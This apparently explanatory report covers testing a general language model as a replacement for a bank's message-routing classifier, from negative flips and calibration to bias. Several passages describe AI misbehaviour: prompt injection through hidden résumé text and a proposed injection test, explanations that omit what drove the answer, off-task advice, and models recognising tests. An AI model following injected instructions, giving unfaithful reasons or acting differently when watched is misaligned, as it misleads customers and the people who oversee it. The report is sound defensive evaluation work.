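The bank's classifier gives the same answer every time, but a general model may not. If it routes a particular fraud report correctly in seven runs out of ten, a single test has a 30% chance of recording a negative flip and will otherwise show no problem.

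Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used repeated runs to separate lasting changes from noise. The method adapts the *Reliable Change Index*, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli put 2,000 questions to each model ten times and calculated this index for each question:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁)/S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs that the old and new models got right, and S is the standard error of the difference. S equals √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²), where SEM₁ and SEM₂ are the two models' measurement errors. Each model's SEM is SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the spread of its scores across questions and r is how consistent those scores are between two halves of the runs. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change.

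Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, two small open models from Meta. Although the overall gain was small, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Cacioli also ran each question once with randomness turned off, as many evaluators do. Those single runs missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they found were not reliable.

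The index uses the same S for every question, which is a weakness. For the two Llama models S was 0.085, so a change of two right answers in ten counted as reliable. But if both versions had an even chance of getting a question right, they would differ by at least that much about half the time through luck alone. The typical change Cacioli counted was much larger, five answers in ten, so the main finding probably still holds. For a decision about a single message, the bank would do better to compare the counts directly, for example with Fisher's exact test. By that test, a fall from ten right answers in ten to five is barely significant at the usual 5% level, and a fall from ten to six is not significant.

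The bank needs to repeat the runs only for the general model. At the price Rodrigues and Vas paid for Claude Haiku, ten runs on all 2,000 messages would cost about $5. Repeating only the 60 negative flips would miss messages that the general model often gets wrong but happened to get right in the first test.

Repeated runs also help the bank decide what to do about each error. If the general model gets a message wrong every time, it is probably misinterpreting something, and clearer instructions may fix that. If it is wrong three times in ten, the message is probably close to the boundary between two queues. The bank should still count these intermittent errors in proportion to how often they happen, because some of the customers who send such messages will reach the wrong team.

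Researchers differ on how many runs to use. Cacioli estimates that three are enough to measure a model reliably across a whole benchmark, which is much easier than judging one message. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* used 50 runs per item. *ReliableEval* (2025) found that the number needed depends on the model and the dataset, so the bank could start with ten and add more for fraud reports with mixed results.

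### Testing with altered inputs

Counting flips only covers messages the bank already has. A *metamorphic test* adds new cases by altering an input in a known way and checking that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a fraud report should stay in the same queue when a typing error is added, but a message should probably move to a different queue when "I made this payment" is changed to "I did not make this payment".

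Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, built a tool that uses such tests to compare two versions of a text classifier. It works as follows:

1. The testers choose some alterations and state the expected effect of each one. Extra spaces, typing errors and different capital letters should change nothing, while adding a negation may need to reverse the answer.
2. The tool applies the alterations to labelled examples and rejects those that do not work, such as a typing error that happens to spell another real word.
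3. It saves the remaining pairs of original and altered text, so that every later version faces the same test.
4. Both models label every original and its altered copy.
5. The tool keeps only the originals that both models label correctly. For each model, it then calculates the *pass rate*, the share of these pairs on which the model behaves as expected.
6. If the new model's pass rate is lower by more than a chosen threshold, the tool reports a regression. It can also block the release, depending on how serious the testers consider that type of failure.

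The tool's most striking result came from a BERT-type model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised the model's accuracy on clean text from 0.465 to 0.726 but made it more sensitive to extra spaces. On the 7,513 original inputs that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when spaces were added fell from 0.691 to 0.447.

The old version may have had an unfair advantage here because it was right less than half the time. A poor model that gives the same answer to most inputs will easily pass a test that rewards unchanged answers. But the result is not isolated. Hossain and colleagues made 81 comparisons across three updates and found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. All 16 came from simple changes such as spaces, typing errors and capital letters.

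Hossain and colleagues tested only small trained classifiers, so their figures do not predict how a general model would perform. But their method suits a substitution well because it needs only each model's inputs and outputs. The bank still needs to count negative flips separately, because step 5 removes them from the comparison. With a general model, the bank should also run each pair several times, or it may mistake random variation for an effect of the alteration.

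Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) took that precaution in a similar test on general models, described in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They ran each benchmark question 20 times on its own and 20 times after a long string of meaningless made-up words that should not affect the answer. To estimate how much change chance would produce, they repeatedly drew samples from the runs without the extra text and compared them with each other. They then subtracted this estimate from the observed change.

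GPT-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.1 points overall, but after the correction it fell by about 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Other questions became easier, which kept the average drop small. The affected questions differed almost completely from one model to another. A list of messages that the bank's old classifier misclassified is therefore probably a poor guide to which ones the new model will get wrong.

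### Building a regression suite

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of test cases that an organisation runs again whenever the model or its setup changes. Xie and colleagues note that it can be an ordinary test set or a collection of critical cases. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a compact suite of core tasks and past failures, and suggests turning any new failure that testers discover into a permanent test. The bank's suite might look like this:

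| Cases | Where the bank finds them | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Core messages | Typical examples for each queue, chosen by the team that handles it | The correct queue |
| Fraud reports | The fraud team's case files, plus the 25 negative flips | The fraud team, in every run |
| Past failures | Complaints, and messages that one team had to pass to another | The correct queue |
| Altered messages | Copies with typing errors, greetings or negations added | The same queue, or the expected change |
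| Matched messages | Pairs that differ only in the customer's name or style of English | The same queue for both |

Zhou advises running the suite after a change to the model version, the instructions, or the documents the system relies on. The tests check for specific failures, such as a new factual error or a missing refusal, so the new output can be worded differently from the old. Allowing different wording matters less for a router, which has one correct answer per message, than for a system that writes replies. Zhou bases the framework on earlier research and on work with an assistant for a clinical research platform, but gives no figures for how many failures such a suite catches.

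The bank has deliberately filled the suite with difficult and costly cases, so the pass rate does not measure a model's overall accuracy. A model that passes 90% of the suite may route 97% of ordinary messages correctly, or it may fail on every kind of fraud report. The bank should therefore set a pass rule for each group of cases rather than rely on a single total.

Passing a case a few times is weak evidence that the model handles it reliably. If a model routes a message correctly in ten runs out of ten, the bank can be 95% confident only that the model's error rate on that message is below about 26%. Testing many similar fraud reports gives better evidence of how the model handles fraud reports in general than running one report many times.

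Engineers will adjust the instructions until the suite passes, and some of those changes will help only with the exact messages in it. The bank should hide some cases from the people who write the instructions. It should also record why anyone removes a case, or the most inconvenient ones may gradually disappear.

### Reducing flips and what it costs

The bank can start by improving the general model's instructions. Casey and colleagues point out that a model and its instructions depend on each other, so an organisation should ideally not judge a new model with instructions suited to another. If the 25 lost fraud reports mostly describe "a payment I don't recognise", adding one sentence to the instructions might recover many of them. The bank would then need new messages to test the change, because it used the old ones to write it.

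Most published remedies change how developers train the new model. *Distillation* trains it to imitate the old model's outputs. Yan and colleagues gave extra weight to the cases the old model had got right. An *ensemble* combines several separately trained models, which evens out their random differences. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) gets a similar benefit by averaging the internal weights of several new models into one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* covers updates that add new categories, and trains the model to keep the old ones clearly separated.

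| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images (Yan and colleagues) | Control over training, and a very slightly higher error rate |
| Ensemble | Flips fell from 6.4% to 1.7% of images (Yan and colleagues) | About 15 times as many parameters to run, and an ensemble as the old model too |
| Averaging weights | About as good as an ensemble | Training several new models, but running only one |
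| Preserving margins | Flips fell from 14.0% to 9.3% on one image collection | Training an additional reference model |
| Mixing old and new search results | BGE's lost searches on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 23 | Running both systems, and a net gain of 873 searches instead of 1,177 |

These methods may help less when the old and new models have little in common. Xie and colleagues found that ensembles cut flips by 56% when the new model was another copy of the same BERT, but by only 21% when it was a larger BERT. Distillation cut them by 31% and 36% respectively, so it was no less effective with the larger model. A bank using a hosted general model usually cannot retrain it in these ways. It could train an open model on the classifier's correct answers, but would then take on much of the training and upkeep it had hoped to avoid.

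A more practical option is to keep the old model and send it the risky cases. Sheng and Lu sent 10% of the questions back to the old version. When they selected those questions using signals that compared the two versions, this fixed between 27% and 31% of the negative flips in the three examples they chose. It also undid some of the new model's improvements, and overall accuracy clearly rose in only one of the three. They picked the signals after seeing the results, so a live system would probably do worse.

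The choice is easier when the organisation knows which group of cases is at risk. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examined a model that predicted health insurance coverage and had become less accurate for one group of people. Using a new model only for that group worked about as well for them as replacing the model for everybody, and it did not change anyone else's predictions. The full replacement affected another group.

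The bank could do something similar by sending a message to the fraud team whenever either model assigns it there. In the test, this rule would have caught all 100 fraud reports, because the general model found the five that the classifier missed. The fraud team would also receive both models' false alarms, and the bank would have to maintain two systems. But the classifier would only need to recognise fraud, so the bank would not have to relabel its data whenever its other teams changed, and it would probably keep most of the saving.

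*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) also gives the model an option not to answer, and sets the threshold by how many correct answers the model would lose. The bank could use such an option to pass uncertain messages to a person. This helps only if the general model is uncertain about the fraud reports it misroutes, which the bank can check on its 25 negative flips.

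### Whether this protects the old model's mistakes

Negative flips include only cases that the old model got right, so the general model loses nothing by correcting 70 of the classifier's 120 errors. If the bank counted every change as a failure, a team that wants the new model could fairly object that the bank was forcing it to copy an outdated one. Yan and colleagues make the same distinction when they propose copying the old model "only when it is right". They point out that an exact copy would have no negative flips but would also bring no improvement.

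Still, if the bank required zero negative flips, it could never update anything, because even retraining the same model with a new random seed causes some. It makes more sense to set a strict limit for fraud reports and a looser one for messages where an error costs $6, and to accept some losses in return for larger gains.

The objection is stronger if the correct answers came from the old model. Suppose the bank took its labels from past routing and assumed that a message was in the right queue unless somebody moved it. Any mistakes that staff never noticed would then count as correct, and each one the general model fixed would count as a negative flip. Before the bank counts these flips against the new model, someone who does not know which model chose which queue should read the 60 messages and decide where they belong.

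## Scores, formats and other outputs that later steps depend on

Negative flips count changes in the model's answer, but the bank's software and staff also depend on its confidence scores, output format and speed. Suppose the classifier gives each message a confidence score. Messages that score 0.90 or more go straight to a queue, and an employee checks the rest first. The software also needs the name of a real queue every time, within a fraction of a second. A general model can route messages more accurately than the classifier and still break any of these steps.

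### What happens to the review cut-off

Take 10,000 messages, and suppose both models are as accurate as they were in the bank's test:

| | Classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 600 | 550 |
| Messages that skip review | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors among those | 120 (2.0%) | 405 (4.5%) |
| Errors left for staff to catch | 480 | 145 |

The general model makes 50 fewer errors, but more than three times as many errors go unreviewed. The team that made the switch might report it as a success because staff now check 1,000 messages instead of 4,000.

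A model is perfectly *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it scores at 0.90 are right, 80% of those it scores at 0.80 are right, and so on. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The bank sorts the answers into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

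ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |share rightₖ − average scoreₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in band k and N is the total. For the general model, the bank might find:

| Score | Messages | Average score | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | 1,000 | 86.0% | 85.5% | 0.5 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 92.5% | 86.7% | 5.8 |
| 0.95 to 0.97 | 1,000 | 96.0% | 86.8% | 9.2 |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 500 | 97.5% | 92.8% | 4.7 |
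| 0.98 or more | 6,500 | 99.0% | 98.4% | 0.6 |

The expected calibration error looks excellent, at about 2.2 points, because most messages are in the top band, where the gap is small. The damage comes from messages scored between 0.90 and 0.97, because about 13% of them are wrong and nobody reads them any more.

Better calibration alone would not solve the problem. If a perfectly calibrated model gave the 9,000 messages an average score of 0.955, it would still make 405 errors on them. The bank chose 0.90 because of how the classifier's scores were spread, and the general model's scores are spread differently.

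### Where a general model's score comes from

A trained classifier chooses a queue by calculating a probability for each one. With a general model, the bank has to decide what to use as the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one kind of score and badly calibrated on another, so a calibration test is valid only for the kind of score it used.

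One option is to use the probability the model assigns to the tokens in the queue's name. This is harder when names begin alike, as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" do. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) arrange the labels as a tree and follow each branch token by token. They also note that closed models expose only limited probabilities. Identical requests can return slightly different probabilities, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation matters mainly between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 and 1. A cut-off of 0.98 should therefore be more stable than one of 0.50.

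The bank can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works with any provider. However, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small models, with three to nine billion parameters, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Position* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, can make calibration worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that the stated confidence of models trained this way is usually less reliable than their token probabilities.

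A third option is to send the same message several times and use the share of runs that agree as the score. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and produce scores only in steps of 0.1, which is too coarse for a cut-off of 0.98. A model that misreads a message the same way every time still gets a perfect score.

Researchers disagree about which score is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that favoured each of the three, and shows that the ranking can depend on the measure used to compare them, even for the same answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared all three for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, chance could explain either result. The program could read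 a stated confidence for only three of 50 competition maths problems. The bank will have to use its own messages to compare whichever scores its provider offers.

### How far recalibration helps

*Recalibration* adjusts the scores after the model has produced them. The simplest common method, *temperature scaling*, applies a single number, chosen using labelled cases, to make all scores more or less extreme.

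In October 2026 Dhar and colleagues tested recalibration on general models that classify text after seeing a few labelled examples in their instructions. They built CalibFormer, a very small separate model that looks at how the general model did on those examples and predicts whether its next answer will be right. They trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tried it on other models and tasks. The table gives the average ECE in points when they picked the examples at random, with the better of two versions of temperature scaling:

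| Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

CalibFormer at least halved the calibration error for every model, and temperature scaling achieved most of that reduction for the two worst-calibrated ones. On requests to a virtual assistant, the task most like the bank's, CalibFormer reduced the ECE of the three open models from 10.7–21.2 points to 4.1–4.9. None of the four is a leading model today, so a newer one may be better or worse calibrated before any correction.

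Recalibration can also make a well-calibrated model worse. On one set of Amazon reviews, Qwen3.5-9B had an ECE of 4.9 points before recalibration. CalibFormer raised it to 5.4 and temperature scaling to at least 7.0. But Dhar and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on only the few examples in each prompt, and a bank with thousands of labelled messages could probably do better.

An organisation that can train its own model could also use training to improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes extra training that reduced the ECE of a score based on repeated answers from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones. Those are large improvements, but a score that is off by 18 points on unfamiliar questions is still a poor basis for skipping review.

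Recalibration is most useful when a later step treats the score as a probability, for example to price a loan. It may add nothing when the score is only compared with a cut-off for review. If the adjusted scores leave the messages in the same order, they separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before, and the bank could move the cut-off instead.

### Resetting the cut-off

The bank first decides what error rate it will accept among unreviewed messages, and keeps the classifier's 2%. It then labels fresh messages and counts the errors above several possible cut-offs. With 10,000 fresh messages that follow the pattern above, it would find:

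| Cut-off | Messages that skip review | Errors among them | Error rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,000 | 405 | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 272 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.97 | 7,000 | 140 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 0.98 | 6,500 | 104 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

A cut-off of 0.97 matches the old error rate in this sample, but the true rate could easily be higher. At 0.98, the upper bound on the error rate is below 2%. Staff would then check 3,500 messages instead of the classifier's 4,000, and 104 errors would go unreviewed instead of 120. Those 500 fewer checks are only a sixth of the saving that seemed possible at the old cut-off.

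The bank should confirm 0.98 on a second batch, because picking the best of several cut-offs favours one that did well on the first by chance. Its original 2,000 test messages would be too few, because the same 1.6% error rate would have an upper bound of about 2.2% and the cut-off would fail. The bank also needs a separate count for fraud reports, where errors cost far more.

After launch, staff should still read a random sample of the messages that skip review. Otherwise the bank will have no labels for those messages and could miss a rise in errors.

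### Refusals, formats and response time

A classifier always picks a queue, but a general model may refuse to answer if a message contains threats, abuse or details of a crime, and some fraud reports contain all three. The bank should include such messages in the test and count refusals separately for each queue. If the testers leave refusals out of the accuracy figure, the model will look better than it is. The software also needs a rule that sends refused messages to a person, not to a default queue where they might wait for days.

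To test the format, the bank can run every raw response through the program that will read it in live use. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) did much the same, counting any output without a valid label as a failure. Format errors like those that ruled out two of Verint's candidates can also appear when somebody changes a setting. Suzuki (2026) turned off the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna normally does before answering, and 53 of 1,400 calls reached the length limit without a readable answer (*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*).

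Renaming a queue can also change a general model's answers, because the model reads the name. A trained classifier gives the same answers whether a queue is called "Card disputes" or "Team 4". *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a language model to label research questions, then replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions word for word. Agreement with the original labels fell to about 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model left one of the codes unused. A bank that renames a queue should therefore rerun its regression suite.

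Claude Haiku took far longer to respond than RoBERTa. The bank should test response time at busy hours, because an average doesn't show the slowest replies. Some calls may also get no answer. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude returned an overload error in one seven-hour period. The bank should record response times, errors and retries, and check what the router does when it gets no reply.

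### Why the same message can get different answers

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, gives the main reason a model can answer the same message differently. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text builds on that choice. The answer to one customer's message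 can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

The company sent an open Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, all of which began with the same 102 tokens. With software that keeps the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, but that software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test.

A router that writes only the name of a queue generates few tokens, so there are few places where its output can diverge between runs. Models that reason at length before answering generate many more, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in them. Some services do not offer temperature zero. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer changes the temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model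 accepts the setting but ignores it, according to the company's documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), so a bank could believe it had fixed the temperature when it had not.

In October 2026, Suzuki tested whether current models give the same label when a request is repeated. Each of 70 requests asked whether documents about a medical device met a stated requirement. Suzuki sent each request five times a day for two days to seven models, each through two services, using temperature zero where the service accepted it. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one label. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra changed its label on 6 of the 70 requests through OpenAI's own service and on 10 through Microsoft's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels all day, but one or two were different the next day. The documents were long and the judgements difficult, so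 a message router would probably vary less.

Repeatability can depend as much on the service as on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5's full response varied on 31 requests through Anthropic's service but on only 2 through Amazon's. A bank should therefore test through the service it will use, over several days, and record the share of messages that get the same queue every time. An organisation that needs exact repeatability, as a drug factory might, can run an open model itself. Suzuki did this with Gemma 4 31B, and all 700 responses matched.

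A model's scores, like its answers, can vary between runs. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) had language models grade 23 students' work five times. With GPT-5 mini, 9.7% of the confidence labels changed between runs. If a system uses these labels to choose which work a person reviews, it could send the same piece of work for review in one run but not in another.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.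 *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough either.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI and other complex models in circulars of 2022 and 2023. It withdrew both in May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), but the duty to give reasons for a refusal remains because it is in the regulation. Regulation B changed again in July 2026, but the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination and special lending programmes, not that duty.

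A conventional scorecard makes it possible to calculate the reasons for a refusal. The commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reporting the largest shortfalls. A prompted language model has no points to compare. It can write a fluent reason, but that reason may not describe what caused the refusal.

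Experiments show that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These rates may not apply to lending, because the models are old and the questions had nothing to do with loans, but a lender should not assume that a stated reason is the real one.

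The reasons a model gives also vary more than its decisions. In Suzuki's test, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 of 70 requests but cited different passages as evidence on 23. A lender that sent the same application to the model twice might get a refusal both times, but with different reasons.

A lender can test the model's stated reasons by changing one factor at a time. Suppose the model refuses an applicant, estimates a 30% risk of default, and gives a short employment history as the reason. The lender changes the history to one typical of approved applicants and runs the application several times, but the estimate stays at 30%. The lender then restores the original history and lowers the applicant's debts, and the estimate falls to 12%. The debts affected the estimate far more than the employment history did, so a notice based on the model's explanation would have been wrong.

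The lender could also take its reasons from these measured effects instead of from the model's text. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of its example methods, though a lender would want legal advice before relying on that for a general model. Measured effects are a weaker basis for reasons when factors normally move together. For example, applicants with a high income and no employment history are unusual, so the model's estimate for such a person may reveal little about the real applicant.

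## Abilities and failures the old model did not have

A lender that lets a language model write its reasons for refusing loans needs a test that its old validation didn't include, and so does the bank with the message router. Suppose the bank's old classifier sorts messages into ten queues and can only fail by picking the wrong one. The bank then tests it by counting its errors on a set of labelled messages. If a general model picks the right queue but adds bad advice for the customer, the bank's test would still count the message as correctly handled.

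### Comparing what each model can accept, produce and do

The bank can work out which new tests it needs by listing what each model can accept, produce and do. For example, the bank might also ask the general model for a one-line summary of each message, since this adds little cost.

| | Classifier | General model | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The text of one message | The message, the bank's instructions, and perhaps attachments and earlier messages | Instructions hidden in the input; names and dialects |
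| Produces | One of ten queues and a score | Any text | Invented details; advice |
| Does | Nothing else | Whatever its tools allow, such as opening an account record or sending a reply | Use of each tool when nobody asked for it |

The bank should fill in the general model's column from the system's actual settings, because a description of the task will probably leave out abilities that somebody switched on for a trial and forgot about. It should then test or block anything the general model can do that the classifier couldn't.

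### Invented content

Language models sometimes state things that are false or appear nowhere in their input, which researchers call *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats these "overconfident, plausible falsehoods" as a special case of ordinary model error. A model learns which text is likely, but likely text can be false, and the training data itself contains mistakes. When asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation, three popular models all gave the wrong title and year.

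At the bank, a customer might write that a payment has gone missing, and the summary might add an amount and date that the customer never gave, such as $400 on 3 May. Staff have no reason to doubt the figure. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper has made a similar error, adding sentences that nobody spoke.

A model can also answer from memory when it should use the text it was given. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that models judging whether one statement implies another may rely on whether the second appeared in their training data. A router with this weakness might treat a message as a scam report because it mentions a company that often appears in news about scams.

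According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), models invent things less often when they choose from a short list of options than when they write freely. *SEER* (2025) measured a task between the two, in which models had to copy out the parts of a text that express emotion. The three worst models, all small, returned passages that were not in the text 12% to 16% of the time. When prompts had the models highlight passages, the rate was 5% or less. The bank might therefore reduce invention considerably by changing how it asks for the summary.

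The *SEER* measure is easy to adapt. A program can check that every amount, date and name in a summary also appears in the customer's message. The test should include messages that leave out the amount or date, because the model may make one up. The program won't detect a summary that says the customer approved a payment when they said they hadn't, so staff also need to read a sample of summaries.

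### Instructions hidden in the input

The classifier cannot follow instructions in a message. A general model receives the bank's instructions and the customer's message together as text, and may follow instructions in either. *Prompt injection* means putting text into the input to change what the model does.

The best evidence of how often people attempt prompt injection comes from recruitment. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence the screening software, such as white letters on a white background or type too small to read. More than 90% of these insertions gave no instructions, only lists of skills or made-up experience, which could also fool an old program that counts keywords. The old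 model was protected against hidden instructions but not against hidden keywords, so the fairest test runs both models on the same altered messages.

A bank's customers have less to gain than job applicants do. Still, some would like a faster queue, and a criminal posing as a customer might want to keep a message from reaching the fraud team.

Limiting the model to a short list of options doesn't prevent prompt injection. *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025) found that hidden text telling a model to skip the question and give a particular answer could change its choice even on simple multiple-choice questions. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) points out that attacks on résumé screening corrupt the decision without breaking any content policy. A filter for harmful output would not block the result, because "recommended for interview" is an ordinary answer.

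To test for this, the bank could take 300 messages whose correct queue it knows and add a sentence to each telling the reader to choose a different queue. It would put the sentence in the body of some messages, in a quoted email in others, and in invisible text if the system reads attachments. It would then count how many messages move to the named queue. That queue should be clearly wrong for the message, because a customer who writes "please pass this to your mortgage team" may be right, and a model that ignored every such request would route messages less well.

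### Going beyond the task

A general model may answer a question when its job is only to pass it on. Zhou defines out-of-scope advice as anything beyond the feature's declared function, and notes that it can break rules or professional norms even when correct. If a customer asks whether to move savings into shares, the router should send the question to the investments queue without commenting on shares.

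*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well general models keep to an assigned job. The researchers gave each model instructions for 21 single-purpose assistants, including one for a bank, and asked questions both within and outside each assistant's job. The off-topic questions came from a general-knowledge exam. In a second version, the researchers disguised these questions as part of the assistant's work.

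| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All of these models are more than a year old, and current ones may do better. But the ranking matters to a bank, because each company's cheaper models did worse overall than its expensive ones, and a bank would probably pick a cheap model for a routine job. GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions, but it also turned away about a third of the people it was supposed to help, so a test needs on-topic questions too.

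Once a general model has answered one question it should have refused, it can become more likely to answer others. Llama 3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% after it had answered a single disguised question. If customers can reply to the system, the bank should test whole conversations as well as single messages.

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the assistant's instructions after each question. Llama 3.3 then refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of the on-topic ones. But with the same reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 56.6% of on-topic questions, down from 96.7%. The bank therefore can't assume a fix that worked on one model will work on another.

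### Information the old model ignored

A classifier trained on the bank's messages learns which words go with which queue. A general model has also learned associations from its wider training, including ones with names and ways of speaking.

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 general models on yes-or-no labelling, collecting about four million answers in an experiment on names and 144,000 in one on dialect. The name experiment changed only a person's first name. The dialect experiment presented the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

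On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call the tone of the dialect version professional, 31 points less likely to call its writer hireable, and 15 points more likely to detect anger in the text. The way people use the word "professional" may partly explain the result on tone, but it can't explain the result on anger. A router that sends angry messages to a complaints team could easily treat two customers with the same problem differently because of their dialect.

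Names had much smaller effects than dialect, and some went in the opposite direction. The models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with White-associated names, by 3 points, but as less self-disciplined, by 6 points. A company that audited only names and hiring might conclude that its model was fair, or even favored minorities, and miss the dialect gap. Törnberg also argues that the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such effects.

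The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, all American, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. However, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models' decisions also disfavoured people who speak German dialects. The bias was usually greater in larger models, so a bank can't expect a larger model to solve the problem.

The old classifier may not have been neutral either. Törnberg cites earlier studies in which trained classifiers flagged African American Vernacular English as toxic too often. The bank should run both models on the same matched pairs and compare how often each model sends the two versions to different queues. If the general model sends both versions to the same queue in all 300 pairs, the bank can be 95% confident that it would split fewer than about 1% of similar pairs. People who speak the dialect should write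 or check the pairs, because a clumsy imitation may change the meaning as well as the dialect.

### When a model recognises a test

General models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

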